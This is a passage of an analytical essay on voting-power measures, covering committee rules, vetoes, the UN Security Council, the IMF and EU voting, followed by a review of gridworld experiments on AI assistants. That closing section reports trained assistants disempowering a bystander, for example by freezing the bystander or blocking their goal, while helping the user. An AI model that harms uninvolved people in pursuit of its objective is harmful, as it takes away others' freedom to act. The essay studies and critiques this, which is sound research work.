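Under all five rules, the committee makes a single yes-or-no decision, so its joint power is 1 bit. Yet the Penrose-Banzhaf sum ranges from 0.75 to 3.

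The odd-even rule is the staircase lamp with three switches, and its sum of 3 is the same 3 bits we got for the lamp by treating the other people's switches as known. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure always equals this kind of information when everyone votes by tossing a coin, because once the other votes are known, the result reveals 1 bit about a decisive vote and nothing about any other. The sum is therefore the upper bound on joint information, and any excess over the joint information is double counting. Of the five rules, only the one where Anna decides everything has no excess.

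For many ordinary decision rules, the Penrose-Banzhaf sum also equals the average number of people who get the result they voted for minus the average number who don't. Ruff and Pukelsheim (2010) prove this in *A probabilistic synopsis of binary decision rules* for rules that meet the three conditions Felsenthal and Machover (2003) require in *A Priori Voting Power*: a proposal passes if everyone votes for it, it fails if everyone votes against it, and extra support never hurts it. Under majority rule, three people split 2–1 three quarters of the time, for a difference of 1, and agree the rest of the time, for a difference of 3. The average is 1.5, as in the table. Under the odd-even rule, which breaks the third condition, the average difference is zero, although the sum of the measures is 3.

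It follows that majority rule has the highest sum of any ordinary rule. On each vote, either the larger camp gets its way or the smaller one does, and majority rule always favours the larger camp. Ruff and Pukelsheim also show that no ordinary rule has a lower sum than unanimity. With n voters, the sum is n/2ⁿ⁻¹ under unanimity, which is already below 0.02 for ten people. Under majority rule it is about

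√(2n/π)

for large n. This is about 8 for 101 voters and about 798 for a million. It grows because the typical gap between two camps of coin-tossers grows with the square root of their number. Each person is decisive less often in the larger group, 0.08% of the time instead of 8%, but there are many more people to add up. Joint power is still 1 bit.

We can also check the goal-based measure here. Anna's two goals are that the proposal passes and that it fails. Under majority rule, with the others voting by coin toss, she can attain each goal with probability ¾. Her capabilities add up to 1.5, which is 1 plus her Penrose-Banzhaf measure, and the same relation holds for every voter under any ordinary rule. With ζ = 1, her power is the logarithm of that sum, or 0.58 bits. Under the odd-even rule she has zero bits, as with the staircase lamp.

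With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham prefer, the three people's powers add up to 0.51 bits under majority rule, 0.26 under unanimity, −1 if Anna decides everything and −3 under the odd-even rule. Both methods rank majority rule above the other ordinary rules in the table, but only the goal-based one ranks the odd-even rule last. The methods also differ on whether one person deciding ranks above unanimity, because with ζ = 2 the two people without influence count as −1 bit each.

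### A total that is always 1

The Shapley-Shubik values add up to 1 under every ordinary rule. In any order of joining, exactly one person tips the result, so each order contributes one unit of credit. Ruff and Pukelsheim point out the "rather strange consequence" that when everyone has one vote, the index is the same under majority rule and unanimity, although a voter in a committee of three is decisive twice as often under majority rule.

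Many researchers have divided each person's Penrose measure by the sum of everyone's, which gives the *Banzhaf index* and creates the same problem as Steiner's fraction for freedom. Felsenthal and Machover give an example with four people. At first, proposals need the support of the first three, and the fourth has no say. Then the fourth gets a vote, and any three votes are enough. Each of the original voters is now decisive ⅜ of the time instead of ¼, but each one's share falls from ⅓ to ¼. Total Penrose-Banzhaf power doubles, from 0.75 to 1.5, but someone who looked only at shares would think that the fourth person had gained at the others' expense.

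Felsenthal and Machover themselves once drew a wrong conclusion from shares. Suppose a body has 16 votes and needs 11 to pass a decision. One voter has 6 votes, another has 5, and five have 1 each. If the voter with 6 takes over one of the single votes, that voter's share of the power falls from 47.8% to 47.2%. In 1995, Felsenthal and Machover concluded from a similar case that the Banzhaf index was unreasonable, since nobody loses power by gaining a vote. They changed their minds three years later. The voter's chance of being decisive rises from 51.6% to 53.1%, and the share falls only because others gain as well. *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (Dubey and Shapley, 1979) had already recommended this undivided measure, but according to Felsenthal and Machover, most people who used the index ignored the advice.

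The Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community is a real example of how the total can change. From 1958 to 1972, France, Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, the Netherlands and Belgium had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Luxembourg was never decisive, because its vote could matter only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, and their votes always added up to an even number. Ruff and Pukelsheim calculate what would have happened if Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg had first voted among themselves and then cast their 5 votes together.

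| How the three smaller countries vote | France, Germany, Italy (each) | Netherlands, Belgium (each) | Luxembourg | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 | 1.31 |
| Together, after a majority vote | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.69 |
| Together, but yes only if all three agree | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

With an internal majority vote, four countries would have gained influence and none would have lost it. With internal unanimity, every country but Luxembourg would have lost influence. The Shapley-Shubik total is 1 in all three cases.

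### Influence or a share of a prize

Felsenthal and Machover argue that the two measures rest on different ideas of power. Penrose measured *influence*, a voter's potential to affect whether proposals pass, while Shapley and Shubik measured a *prize share*, the part of a fixed reward that a voter can expect if the winners divide it.

They argue that many researchers confused the two and treated influence like money, which can be added up and handed out. If France and Germany each have £0.3125 million and Belgium has £0.1875 million, they have £0.8125 million together. The three countries' Penrose-Banzhaf measures in the 1958 Council were the same numbers, but if they had always voted together, their bloc would have been decisive only 75% of the time. The measures are probabilities of events that can happen at once, so adding them counts some of the same influence more than once and doesn't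 give the probability that at least one of the events happens.

In other cases the sum is too low. Felsenthal and Machover (2000), in *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, discuss four Mediterranean members of the European Union's Council. The four countries' influence added up to 0.325, but a bloc of all four would have had an influence of 0.355. The bloc's share of power would still have been smaller than the members' combined shares, 0.25 rather than 0.32, because pooling also changed how often the other countries were decisive. The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis treated the smaller share as a loss of power and asked why governments would ever pool their votes.

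Garrett and Tsebelis's objection would be reasonable if the Council were dividing a prize, as some votes do. For example, if three parties win equal numbers of seats, and any two can form a government and divide the ministries, each party can expect a third of the ministries on average. The sociologist James Coleman, who criticised the prize-share view in 1971, allowed an exception for party conventions, where delegations that back the winning candidate may get rewards. He thought most votes were different, because a law or a tax has its own consequences, which the winners can't divide as they like.

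The prize-share view has another advantage for anyone who wants a total. A committee's joint power is 1 bit under any ordinary rule, and its members' Shapley-Shubik values add up to exactly 1. The values can therefore divide credit for the group's result among its members without counting any of it twice. However, we knew the total before calculating anyone's value, and the division depends on Shapley's axioms for sharing a reward. Felsenthal and Machover consider those axioms open to challenge because nobody has a convincing general theory of bargaining among more than two people.

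In 1977 the mathematician Philip Straffin also derived the Shapley-Shubik index without a prize, as a measure of influence. He assumed that each proposal has a popularity p, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that everyone votes yes with probability p. Under majority rule, Anna is decisive when Ben and Cara disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Under unanimity, she is decisive when both vote yes, which has probability p². Averaged over all values of p, both probabilities are ⅓.

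Majority rule and unanimity give people the same influence if their opinions are related in this way. Unanimous support is more common than if people voted by independent coin flips, which makes individual votes matter more under unanimity and less under majority rule. Felsenthal and Machover object that Straffin's voters behave like clones, so the index no longer describes the voting rule alone.

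### Do people vote like coins?

Treating votes as coin tosses is a simplification, which Penrose defended in 1952 by saying that a representative's future decisions are hard to predict, so votes are more random than they seem to the people casting them. Felsenthal and Machover give a better defence, that the assumption isolates the effect of the rule. A constitution has to last while governments, policies and alliances change. Britain and Spain, for example, may disagree about fishing and agree on the next proposal. In *A Priori Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover compare equal voting power to equality before the law, which doesn't guarantee anyone equal success.

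Garrett and Tsebelis thought that measures which ignore preferences and complicated procedures had no place in the study of the European Union. That goes too far if the question is how fairly a constitution distributes votes. But if the question is how much power people have, the total depends heavily on the assumption that each person is equally likely to vote yes or no. Suppose 101 people vote by majority, and each votes yes with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. The chance that a given vote is decisive falls from 8% to 1%, and the sum of these chances falls from 8 to about 1. With a million voters, a probability of 0.51 reduces the sum from 798 to practically zero.

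Several researchers have tried to include what voters want in measures of power. Shenoy (1982), in *The Banzhaf Power Index for Political Games*, takes ideology into account. In 1999, Bernard Steunenberg and two colleagues proposed a measure that compares how close results come, on average, to what a voter wants with how close they come to what someone without influence wants. Felsenthal and Machover show that this is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant if we know nothing about anyone's preferences. If we do know them, the measure can count luck as influence. For example, if Anna decides everything and Ben has no vote but always wants what she wants, they get the same score.

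Voters who agree also create a problem for decisiveness. If Anna, Ben and Cara always vote the same way, every result is 3–0 and no single vote is decisive. The sum is then zero if we use their actual behaviour instead of coin flips, even though any two of them could reverse the result. In *Groups Can Make a Difference*, Beisbart (2008) adds further measures of how far each voter can join groups whose votes together make a difference, and recommends them particularly for votes that aren't independent. Adding up all of these figures would count the same result many times, as with the earlier proposal to measure every subgroup.

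Arash Abizadeh, whose definition of social power came up in the discussion of M's lock, and the mathematician Adrian Vetta offer another answer. In *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021), they give voters partial credit for contributing to a result even when their votes aren't decisive. They imagine votes changing at random, one after another, and measure a voter's power as the expected chance of being decisive somewhere along that path (Abizadeh and Vetta 2024, the published version). In a 3–0 vote, Anna isn't decisive, but she would become decisive if Ben changed sides.

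This matters for permanent minorities. Suppose 100 people decide everything by majority vote, and 60 of them always vote together against the other 40. No one is ever decisive, so decisiveness doesn't distinguish the two sides. The coin-toss assumption gives all 100 the same power. With partial credit, the 60 have some power because they contribute to the results, while the 40 contribute nothing. *How Much Power Does a Voter Have?*, a post by Abizadeh for *The Journal of Politics*, argues that this is why members of a permanent minority have less voting power than others even if every vote has the same weight.

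Partial credit therefore seems better for comparing people, but it makes the sum worse. A decisive voter keeps full credit and other voters now get some too, so under majority rule the amount by which the sum exceeds joint power can only grow.

### Power outside voting

The Penrose-Banzhaf sum measures how many more people get their way than don't only if extra support never hurts a proposal. Many everyday situations don't meet this condition, including the staircase lamp and the beach that ten neighbours each want to themselves. In such situations, people can always be decisive and still get what they want no more often than if they had no influence. It is therefore better to calculate how often people get what they want than how often their actions make a difference.

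Coin tosses are also harder to justify, since S's power depends on how M is likely to use her lock. And outside a committee there is usually no agreed list of proposals.

The list of decisions can affect the total as much as the voting rule does. Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara each have a lamp in their own flat. If each controls their own lamp, their Penrose-Banzhaf measures add up to 3, and their joint power is 3 bits. If all three vote by majority on every lamp, each person's measure is ½ for each lamp, and the sum rises to 4.5. Joint power is still 3 bits, but each person has the light they want at home only 75% of the time. If everyone's goals cover all three lamps, the sum of Heitzig and Potham's measure also rises, from −3 to 1.5 bits with ζ = 2. So choosing rules by either sum would favour majority votes on the lamps in people's own homes.

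Counting only people's power over their own situations prevents this. The Penrose-Banzhaf sum then falls from 3 to 1.5 when the neighbours start voting on one another's lamps, and the goal-based sum from 3 bits to 0.5. When a decision really is shared, such as whether to repair the roof, nobody has a claim to decide alone, and the theorem about majority rule is a reason to vote.

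## Scoring vetoes, checks and balances

Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara each vote by tossing a coin. If a proposal needs a unanimous vote, each of them has a Penrose-Banzhaf measure, or chance of being decisive, of ¼. If one yes vote is enough, Anna's vote matters only when the other two vote no, so her measure is again ¼. But one proposal in eight passes under the first rule, and seven in eight pass under the second. Anna can block any proposal under the first rule, but under the second she can block one only if Ben and Cara also vote no. To score a veto, we have to separate the power to block proposals from the power to pass them.

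### Coleman's three measures

James Coleman proposed measures that separate them, and *The use of Coleman's power indices* (Leech 2002) gives the formulas. Suppose each of n people votes by tossing a coin, so there are 2ⁿ equally likely ways of voting. Let W be the number of ways in which a proposal passes, and D the number of those in which it would have failed if Anna had voted no instead of yes.

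power to act = W / 2ⁿ

power to prevent = D / W

power to initiate = D / (2ⁿ − W)

The whole body's power to act is the chance that a proposal passes. Anna's power to prevent is the chance that she could have stopped a proposal that passed, and her power to initiate is the chance that she could have rescued one that failed. The same D appears in both of Anna's measures, because every pass she could turn into a failure has a matching failure she could turn into a pass.

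Under majority rule, four of the eight ways of voting pass a proposal, and Anna is decisive in the two where only one other person votes yes. So the power to act is 4/8, and her powers to prevent and to initiate are both 2/4. Under unanimity, only one way of voting passes a proposal, and she is decisive in it. The power to act is then 1/8, her power to prevent is 1 and her power to initiate is 1/7.

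| Rule | Power to act | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | ½ | ½ each | ½ each |
| Unanimity | ⅛ | 1 each | 1/7 each |
| Any one member can act | ⅞ | 1/7 each | 1 each |
| Anna and at least one other | ⅜ | Anna 1, others ⅓ | Anna 3/5, others 1/5 |
| Anna decides | ½ | Anna 1, others 0 | Anna 1, others 0 |

Unanimity therefore gives people more power than majority rule if we count the power to prevent action, and less if we count the power to initiate it. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure can't show this because, as Leech points out, it is the harmonic mean of the two powers. Under unanimity, the power to prevent is 1 and the power to initiate is 1/7, so the measure is ¼. It is also ¼ when any one member can act.

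Coleman's examples of a rule that lets any one member act are a fire alarm, which anyone can set off, and a stream that any of several farmers can pollute. Each farmer has full power to initiate pollution and very little to prevent it. Stopping the pollution would probably take a majority vote, so it is harder than starting it.

Under majority rule, the powers to prevent and to initiate are equal, so people often ignore the distinction. *Coalitions & Voting Power in the Greek Parliament of 2012* (2018) uses Coleman's measures only for the presidential election, which required 60% of the votes. *Voting Power* (2012) restates these measures so that they work without coin tosses. In this version, the power to initiate is how much Anna's yes raises the chance of passing, divided by the most it could rise. Under unanimity, her yes raises the chance from ⅛ to ¼, which is 1/7 of the possible rise.

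### The Security Council and the IMF

The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), each with a veto. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the rules nearly immobilised the Council at first and that its later enlargement reduced its power to act further. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011), in *Squaring the Circle*, put the Council's power to act at 2.78% with its original 11 members and 2.59% with the 15 it has had since 1965.

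We can check the second figure by hand. A resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. If each member votes by tossing a coin, the five all vote yes one time in 32, and at least four of the other ten do so in 848 of 1,024 cases. Multiplying these probabilities gives 2.59%. Without vetoes, the same nine-vote rule would give the 15 countries a power to act of 30%.

A permanent member of the UN Security Council has a power to prevent action of 100%, but a power to initiate it of only 2.7%. For the other members, the figures are 9.9% and 0.26%. The veto therefore makes each permanent member very good at blocking action, but hardly any better than other countries at getting action taken if the other four permanent members object.

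Real votes are not coin tosses, so Hosli and colleagues repeated the calculation with the permanent members' votes correlated as they had been in the UN General Assembly from 1946 to 2002. The results barely changed, because agreement among the three Western members roughly offset their disagreement with Russia and China. The 2.6% figure is still not an estimate of how many real resolutions pass, because governments trade votes beforehand and rarely put a draft they expect to fail to a vote. Coleman himself warned against using his measures to predict behaviour.

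These scores are more useful for comparing rules. Hosli and colleagues calculated that a proposal to abolish the vetoes and enlarge the Security Council would raise its power to act to over 27%. The African Union's proposal to add six permanent members with vetoes would reduce it to less than half a per cent. The figure would in fact be below 0.05%, because if the eleven permanent members voted by tossing coins, they would all vote yes only once in 2,048 votes on average.

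John Maynard Keynes saw the same trade-off in 1943, when he led the British side in negotiating what became the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The Americans, who had 33% of the votes, wanted major decisions to require 80%, which would give them a veto. According to Leech, Keynes replied that the rule would limit America's power to get changes it wanted as much as it helped America stop changes it didn't want. The Americans got their veto. The IMF came to require 85% for special decisions, and Leech finds that under this rule every measure of power for the five largest members is close to zero, except America's power to prevent, which is 1.

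A body can also become much more able to act with little change in how power is divided among its members. The Council of the European Union decides many questions by a vote of 15 of its 27 countries, representing 65% of the population. In *Voting Power in the Council of the European Union*, Petróczy and Csató (2026) calculate the Council's power to act as 13.2%. Other thresholds could raise it to 20.8% while changing every country's Shapley-Shubik index by less than 3.5%. They don't claim that a higher figure is better, because decisions might be less stable if more combinations of countries could pass them.

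### The United States legislature

A federal law needs a majority in the House of Representatives, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature. If everyone votes by coin toss, each of the three agrees about half the time, so the power to act is about ⅛, the same as for Anna, Ben and Cara under unanimity. Congress can also override the president's veto with two-thirds of each chamber. Coleman estimated that this contributes "probably .066 of the total" power to enact laws.

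A contribution of 6.6% is far too large if legislators vote as if by independent coin tosses. Two-thirds of the 435 representatives would then vote yes less than once in 100 billion votes, so the override would add practically nothing. If votes are related through each proposal's popularity, as Straffin assumed, the override contributes about 13%. Its importance therefore depends almost entirely on how much legislators agree, which can't be determined from the rules alone.

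The override also changes how much power senators have relative to representatives. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* (2023) estimates that a senator has 2.26 times the voting power of a representative when the president doesn't veto a bill, but only 1.06 times when he does.

*Power index rankings in bicameral legislatures and the US legislative system* (2017) shows that a chamber can make its members more powerful than those of the other chamber by requiring more votes to pass a bill. The power they gain is mostly power to prevent. If the House required a two-thirds vote for every bill, a representative's power to prevent would rise from about 4% to 34% under coin-toss voting. But the House would pass almost nothing, so its members would have a larger share of a much smaller total influence.

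### Dividing the power to act

The Coleman-Shapley index divides a body's power to act among its members. In the calculation, every member starts by always voting no, and then members switch one at a time, in random order, to voting by coin toss. Each member gets credit for how much their switch raises the chance that a proposal passes, averaged over all the orders.

Under majority rule, Anna adds nothing if she switches first and ¼ if she switches second or third, so her index is ⅙. Under unanimity, only the last person to switch adds anything, and that person adds ⅛, so Anna's index is 1/24. If proposals need Anna and at least one other person, she gets 5/24 and the others get 2/24 each. On the Security Council, each permanent member gets 0.40 of the 2.59 percentage points and each other member gets 0.06.

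The index also separates two parts of a member's influence. If Anna always voted no instead of tossing a coin, the chance of passing would fall by ¼ under majority rule and by ⅛ under unanimity, which is half her Penrose-Banzhaf measure in each case. Her own index, ⅙ under majority rule and 1/24 under unanimity, accounts for that much of the fall. The remaining 1/12 in each case is what Ben and Cara would lose because she was blocking them. So a third of her influence under majority rule, and two-thirds under unanimity, is her effect on what the others can achieve, or power over others in the terms used for M's lock.

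Laruelle and Valenciano (2005), in *Potential and ‘Power of a Collectivity to Act’*, connect Coleman's measure to the potential, a single number that game theorists use to describe a whole game. A player's value is the amount this number drops when that player leaves.

For computing a total, the Coleman-Shapley index has an advantage over both indices from the previous section. Its values add up to the chance that a proposal passes, without double counting, and this sum changes with the voting rule, unlike the Shapley-Shubik total. But the index gives no credit for the seven in eight proposals that fail under unanimity. We divide up the chance of passing on the assumption that the purpose of power is to change things, but we could just as well divide up the chance of failing, which would rank unanimity above majority rule.

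### Scoring the rules by people's goals

Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't need this assumption, because it counts both Anna's chance of getting "pass" and her chance of getting "fail". I use their preferred ζ = 2, ξ = 1 and no discounting for delay. The other members again toss coins.

Under majority rule, a voter can get whichever result she wants three-quarters of the time, so her power is log₂ (9/16 + 9/16), or 0.17 bits. Under unanimity, she can always make a proposal fail but can make it pass only a quarter of the time, so her power is log₂ (1 + 1/16), or 0.09 bits. A dictator has 1 bit, and each of the others has −1 bit, as before.

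The aggregate P, which gives more weight to the least powerful, follows from these figures.

| Rule | Individual power in bits | P |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.17 each | −1.42 |
| Unanimity | 0.09 each | −1.50 |
| Any one member can act | 0.09 each | −1.50 |
| Anna and at least one other | Anna 0.64, others −0.30 | −1.63 |
| Anna decides | Anna 1, others −1 | −2.17 |

Majority rule scores slightly higher than unanimity, and a veto for everyone scores higher than a veto for Anna alone. The first result depends on the size of the group. With five people, unanimity scores higher. Each person has 0.01 bits under unanimity, so P is −2.32. Under majority rule, each person gets the result they want 69% of the time and has −0.08 bits, so P is −2.40.

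With ζ = 2, each person's power approaches −1 bit under majority rule and zero under unanimity as the group grows, because this setting favors reliability. A veto guarantees one of the two results, while a single vote in a large majority makes neither much more likely. With ζ = 1, majority rule scores higher for any odd number of people from three up. Heitzig and Potham chose the value of ζ largely for its neatness, but whether their measure favors vetoes for a committee of five depends on it.

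P is also the same for unanimity and for the rule that lets any one member act. It treats passing and failing alike, so it doesn't distinguish a body that almost never acts from one that almost always does. Reporting Coleman's power to act alongside P would show the difference.

### A majority that can expel a member

So far, no vote has affected who may vote later. Now suppose that before the three people vote on a proposal, a majority may expel one member. If it does, the remaining two vote on the proposal, and a coin toss breaks any tie.

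Each remaining member gets the result they want three times in four, either because the other remaining member agrees or because the coin lands their way. They therefore keep 0.17 bits each, while the expelled member has −1 bit. Under unanimity nobody can be expelled against their will, since they could veto it.

We compare the rules by averaging 2^(−P) over what might happen, as Heitzig and Potham's long-term aggregate does when its time and uncertainty parameters are 1. Lower values are better. A person with I bits of power contributes 2^(−I) to the figure.

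Majority, nobody expelled: 3/1.125 = 2.667

Majority, one member expelled: 2/1.125 + 1/0.5 = 3.778

Unanimity: 3/1.0625 = 2.824

If e is the probability that the majority expels someone, the two rules score the same when

(1 − e) × 2.667 + e × 3.778 = 2.824

which gives e = 0.157/1.111, or about 0.14. Unanimity is therefore better once the chance of an expulsion is above 14%.

This threshold falls to 9% with ξ = 2, which protects the least powerful more strongly, and rises to 16% if we average P instead of 2^(−P). It also falls if the danger recurs. Over ten votes that count equally, a 3% risk before each vote is enough to make unanimity better, provided that an expelled member never returns and the majority expels no one else. A constitution governs many votes, so even a small risk can justify a strong safeguard.

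But the committee could prevent expulsions without a veto on everything. It could require unanimity to expel a member and decide everything else by majority. P would then be −1.42 no matter how much the majority wanted to expel someone, which is better than requiring unanimity for everything at any level of risk.

### Protecting rights and protecting privilege

The case for vetoes is strongest when there is a permanent minority. Suppose Anna and Ben always want the same thing, and their wishes are independent of Cara's. Under majority rule, Anna and Ben always get their way and have 1 bit each, while Cara has −1. Under unanimity, each person can guarantee that a proposal fails and has an even chance of getting one passed, so each has 0.32 bits. The plain sum falls from 1 to 0.97, but P rises from −1.58 to −1.26.

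Heitzig and Potham defend their strong aversion to inequality by appealing to minimal individual rights. A veto can protect such rights, but it isn't the same as having them. If Cara can veto any proposal about the lamp in her own flat, she can stop the neighbours from switching it off, but she still needs their votes to switch it on. If she controlled the lamp herself, she could both prevent changes and initiate them.

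A veto protects privilege equally well. Suppose only Cara may use a garden, so she has four options while Anna and Ben have one each, and P is −1.17. Sharing the garden would give each of them two options and raise P to −0.58, but Cara could veto the change. A score for the voting rule alone can't distinguish this case from the last one, because it doesn't include what people already have. Whether a veto helps depends on whether the majority would make things more equal or less.

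Changing the UN Charter takes the agreement of two-thirds of the General Assembly and all five permanent members of the Security Council, so no permanent member can lose its veto without consenting. Hosli and colleagues report that a high-level panel in 2004 called the veto anachronistic but saw no practical way to remove it.

Even so, the UN was arguably right to accept the veto. The American Historical Association doubts that the great powers would have ratified the Charter if others could have imposed sanctions on them against their will. If the alternative was no Security Council, we should compare the Council's original power to act, 2.78%, with zero rather than with its power under majority rule. But this argument justifies only as strong a veto as members needed in order to join, and circumstances may have changed since 1945.

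*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (2024) emphasises that the founders also limited the veto, for example by excluding procedural questions, which helped the UN to work as a forum for discussion. The 2004 panel wanted to restrict the veto further, to matters where vital interests are at stake. That resembles the committee that requires unanimity only for expulsions, except that someone has to decide which interests are vital, and the countries with vetoes have a reason to interpret the term broadly.

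### Deadlock and bargaining

When a vote fails, things usually stay as they are, and the scores above count this as one of two equally useful results. That is reasonable for a vote on painting the hall. But suppose the roof is leaking, and each of the three neighbours now has four options at home but will have only one if it collapses. A collapse would lower P from 0.42 to −1.58. All three might want the roof repaired and still veto every plan that makes them pay for it. Their vetoes could leave everyone worse off, including themselves, and only a measure that includes what happens after the vote would show the loss.

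Bargaining can break such a deadlock, which is one reason real bodies with vetoes pass more proposals than the coin-toss figures suggest. A veto may even produce better decisions if it forces a majority to find a plan the minority can accept. But it also lets people demand favors in return for their agreement. Cara might refuse to vote for the roof repair unless the others give her the best parking space. Her influence over parking then comes from her veto over the roof, and we would miss it if we scored each vote separately.

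How often someone uses a veto is also a poor guide to its effect. Hosli and colleagues cite figures showing that the Soviet Union had to use its veto 105 times before 1970, while the United States never used one. The United States could usually find enough allies to stop a resolution from coming to a vote. Between 1970 and the mid-1990s, when it was more often isolated, it used its veto 70 times.

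A private threat to veto may be enough, which the writer Céline Nahory calls the "hidden veto". In 2004, France drafted a resolution on protecting children in armed conflict that drew on a list of affected places. Hosli and colleagues report that Britain and Russia objected because the list included Northern Ireland and Chechnya. After private talks, the text referred to "situations of concern" instead of armed conflicts, and the Council adopted it unanimously. If we count only "pass" and "fail" as possible outcomes, all 15 members got a pass and nobody blocked anything. To count what Britain and Russia achieved, we would have to include the wording in the outcomes too.

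## Testing the measure in simulated worlds

A committee has written rules, so we can work out exactly what each vote can do. Most of life has no such rules, but a simulation does, because a programmer wrote them. We can also train a system to raise one simulated person's power and then measure how everyone else's changes. Yang and colleagues did this with an assistant, the user it serves and a bystander.

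### Two people, an assistant and some boxes

Each simulated world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, score a point when they reach it, and then get a new goal elsewhere. They can't walk through the boxes, which only the assistant can move. Both people follow a standard route-planning program, so neither learns from what the assistant does.

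The assistant learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high score. Under *empowerment maximisation*, its score is an estimate of how much the user's actions affect the near future. Under *goal inference*, it works out which square the user is heading for and scores by helping them get there. Neither score takes the bystander into account.

To find out whether training harmed the bystander, Yang and colleagues compare the trained assistant with one that chooses its actions at random. They add up the bystander's empowerment over a run of 50 steps, with later steps counting slightly less, and define bystander disempowerment as

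D = J(random assistant) − J(trained assistant)

where J is that sum. If the bystander's empowerment adds up to 12 bits with the random assistant and 9 bits with the trained one, D is 3 bits. The trained assistant disempowers the bystander whenever D is above zero.

They also prove a theorem about when this happens. An action is a trade-off if it raises the user's long-run empowerment and lowers the bystander's, compared with what the random assistant would do. Pushing a box into a passage that only the bystander needs might be one. By the theorem, the bystander ends up with less empowerment if the trained assistant chooses trade-offs so much more often than the random one that the extra losses outweigh anything the bystander gains in other ways. For example, 20 extra trade-offs that each lower the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.1 bits add up to a loss of at least 2 bits, so the bystander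 is worse off unless they gain that much elsewhere. The theorem does little more than add up gains and losses, and it can't be used to predict how often assistants will choose trade-offs.

To show this, Yang and colleagues tested four kinds of assistant, each in 100 computer-generated layouts, and trained each assistant on both objectives. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

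| What the assistant can do | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The difference between the objectives could easily be due to chance for the two assistants that have to stand next to a box to move it, but it is far too large to be chance for the other two. The layouts were the same for both objectives, so the harm must depend on the assistant's objective and not just on the shape of the room.

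A more capable assistant was sometimes better for the bystander. Under empowerment maximisation, the rate fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant no longer had to stand next to the boxes. Yang and colleagues suggest that such an assistant has more ways to help the user and so is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. Some of the harm came from the assistant physically getting in the way. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

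If the percentages follow the definition, they count any loss to the bystander, however small. Noise in the training and the estimates could then make an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander come out slightly worse than a random one in about half the layouts. So a rate of 43% doesn't show that training tends to harm bystanders, although 96% clearly does. The sizes of the losses would be more informative, but Yang and colleagues plot these for only one layout of each kind, chosen from those where the bystander lost most.

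The program that generates the layouts also starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them, puts boxes next to them, and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's route. The rates therefore come from rooms where the user needs help but the bystander mostly doesn't, at least at the start.

### To freeze or not to freeze

In the last row, where the assistant could freeze the bystander, goal inference led to disempowerment in nearly every layout. In the layout that Yang and colleagues examined closely, the assistant froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The researchers think the assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and that freezing the bystander removes it.

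Under empowerment maximisation, the rate was 27%, close to the 31% for an assistant that couldn't freeze anyone. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that this is because the estimate of the user's empowerment assumes that the bystander moves at random, so the assistant already allows for the bystander's movements and has no incentive to stop them.

This doesn't obviously follow. Suppose the user and the bystander stand on opposite sides of a doorway that only one of them can use. Each can try to go through or wait, and if both try, chance decides who gets through. If the bystander tries half the time, a user who wants to go through succeeds three times in four. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, the user has log₂ (1 + 9/16) = 0.64 bits of power. If the assistant freezes the bystander, the user can always get through and has 1 bit. So a bystander's random movement can be a reason to freeze them. Freezing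 the bystander also raises the user's power on an information measure, from 0.55 bits to 1 if the user tries to go through half the time.

Perhaps the assistant gained very little by freezing the bystander because the bystander seldom got in the user's way in these grids. One could test the paper's hypothesis by training the same assistant with an estimate in which the bystander heads for a goal instead of wandering.

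The comparison with a random assistant may also explain part of the low rate. If freezing the bystander is one of twenty possible actions, an assistant that picks actions at random keeps the bystander frozen about 14% of the time. A trained assistant that never freezes anyone looks good by comparison, even if it does some harm with the boxes.

In another layout, the trained assistant looks worse because it is compared with a random one. The bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant learns to leave the box where it is because moving it never helps the user. Yang and colleagues count this as disempowerment by omission, since a random assistant would sometimes move the box. If the comparison were with an assistant that did nothing, the bystander would have lost nothing. Both comparisons are reasonable, and having both would be useful because they answer different questions.

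### What the estimate leaves out

Yang and colleagues define empowerment as the information that a person's next three actions carry about the state of the world after them. Their published algorithm calculates only how much information the first action carries about the square where the person ends up. For each possible first action, it simulates many futures in which the person takes that action and then everyone, including the person, moves at random for two more steps.

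Counting only the first move can make a large difference. Suppose someone in a long corridor steps left or right three times, choosing each step by a coin toss. Together, the three steps carry 1.81 bits of information about where the person ends up. If we count only the first step and treat the other two as noise, the figure is 0.31 bits. The algorithm measures how much one move still affects the outcome after random later moves, which is not much like the power of someone who can plan.

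The algorithm records only the person's own position, so M would get no credit for her lock on S's door. The experiments therefore can't show what an assistant would do if its measure rewarded control over others. These worlds also contain very little of that control, since neither person can move a box or freeze the other. The results are about an assistant that helps one person at another's expense, not about people who limit one another.

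The algorithm also moves the assistant at random. Under the definition, the bystander's empowerment should depend on what the trained assistant would do next, but in the algorithm it depends only on where everyone is and whether anyone is frozen. Suppose the assistant would freeze the bystander as soon as they approached a certain door. Until that happens, the algorithm assigns the bystander the same empowerment as if the assistant were harmless. The republican objection to M's unused lock applies here too.

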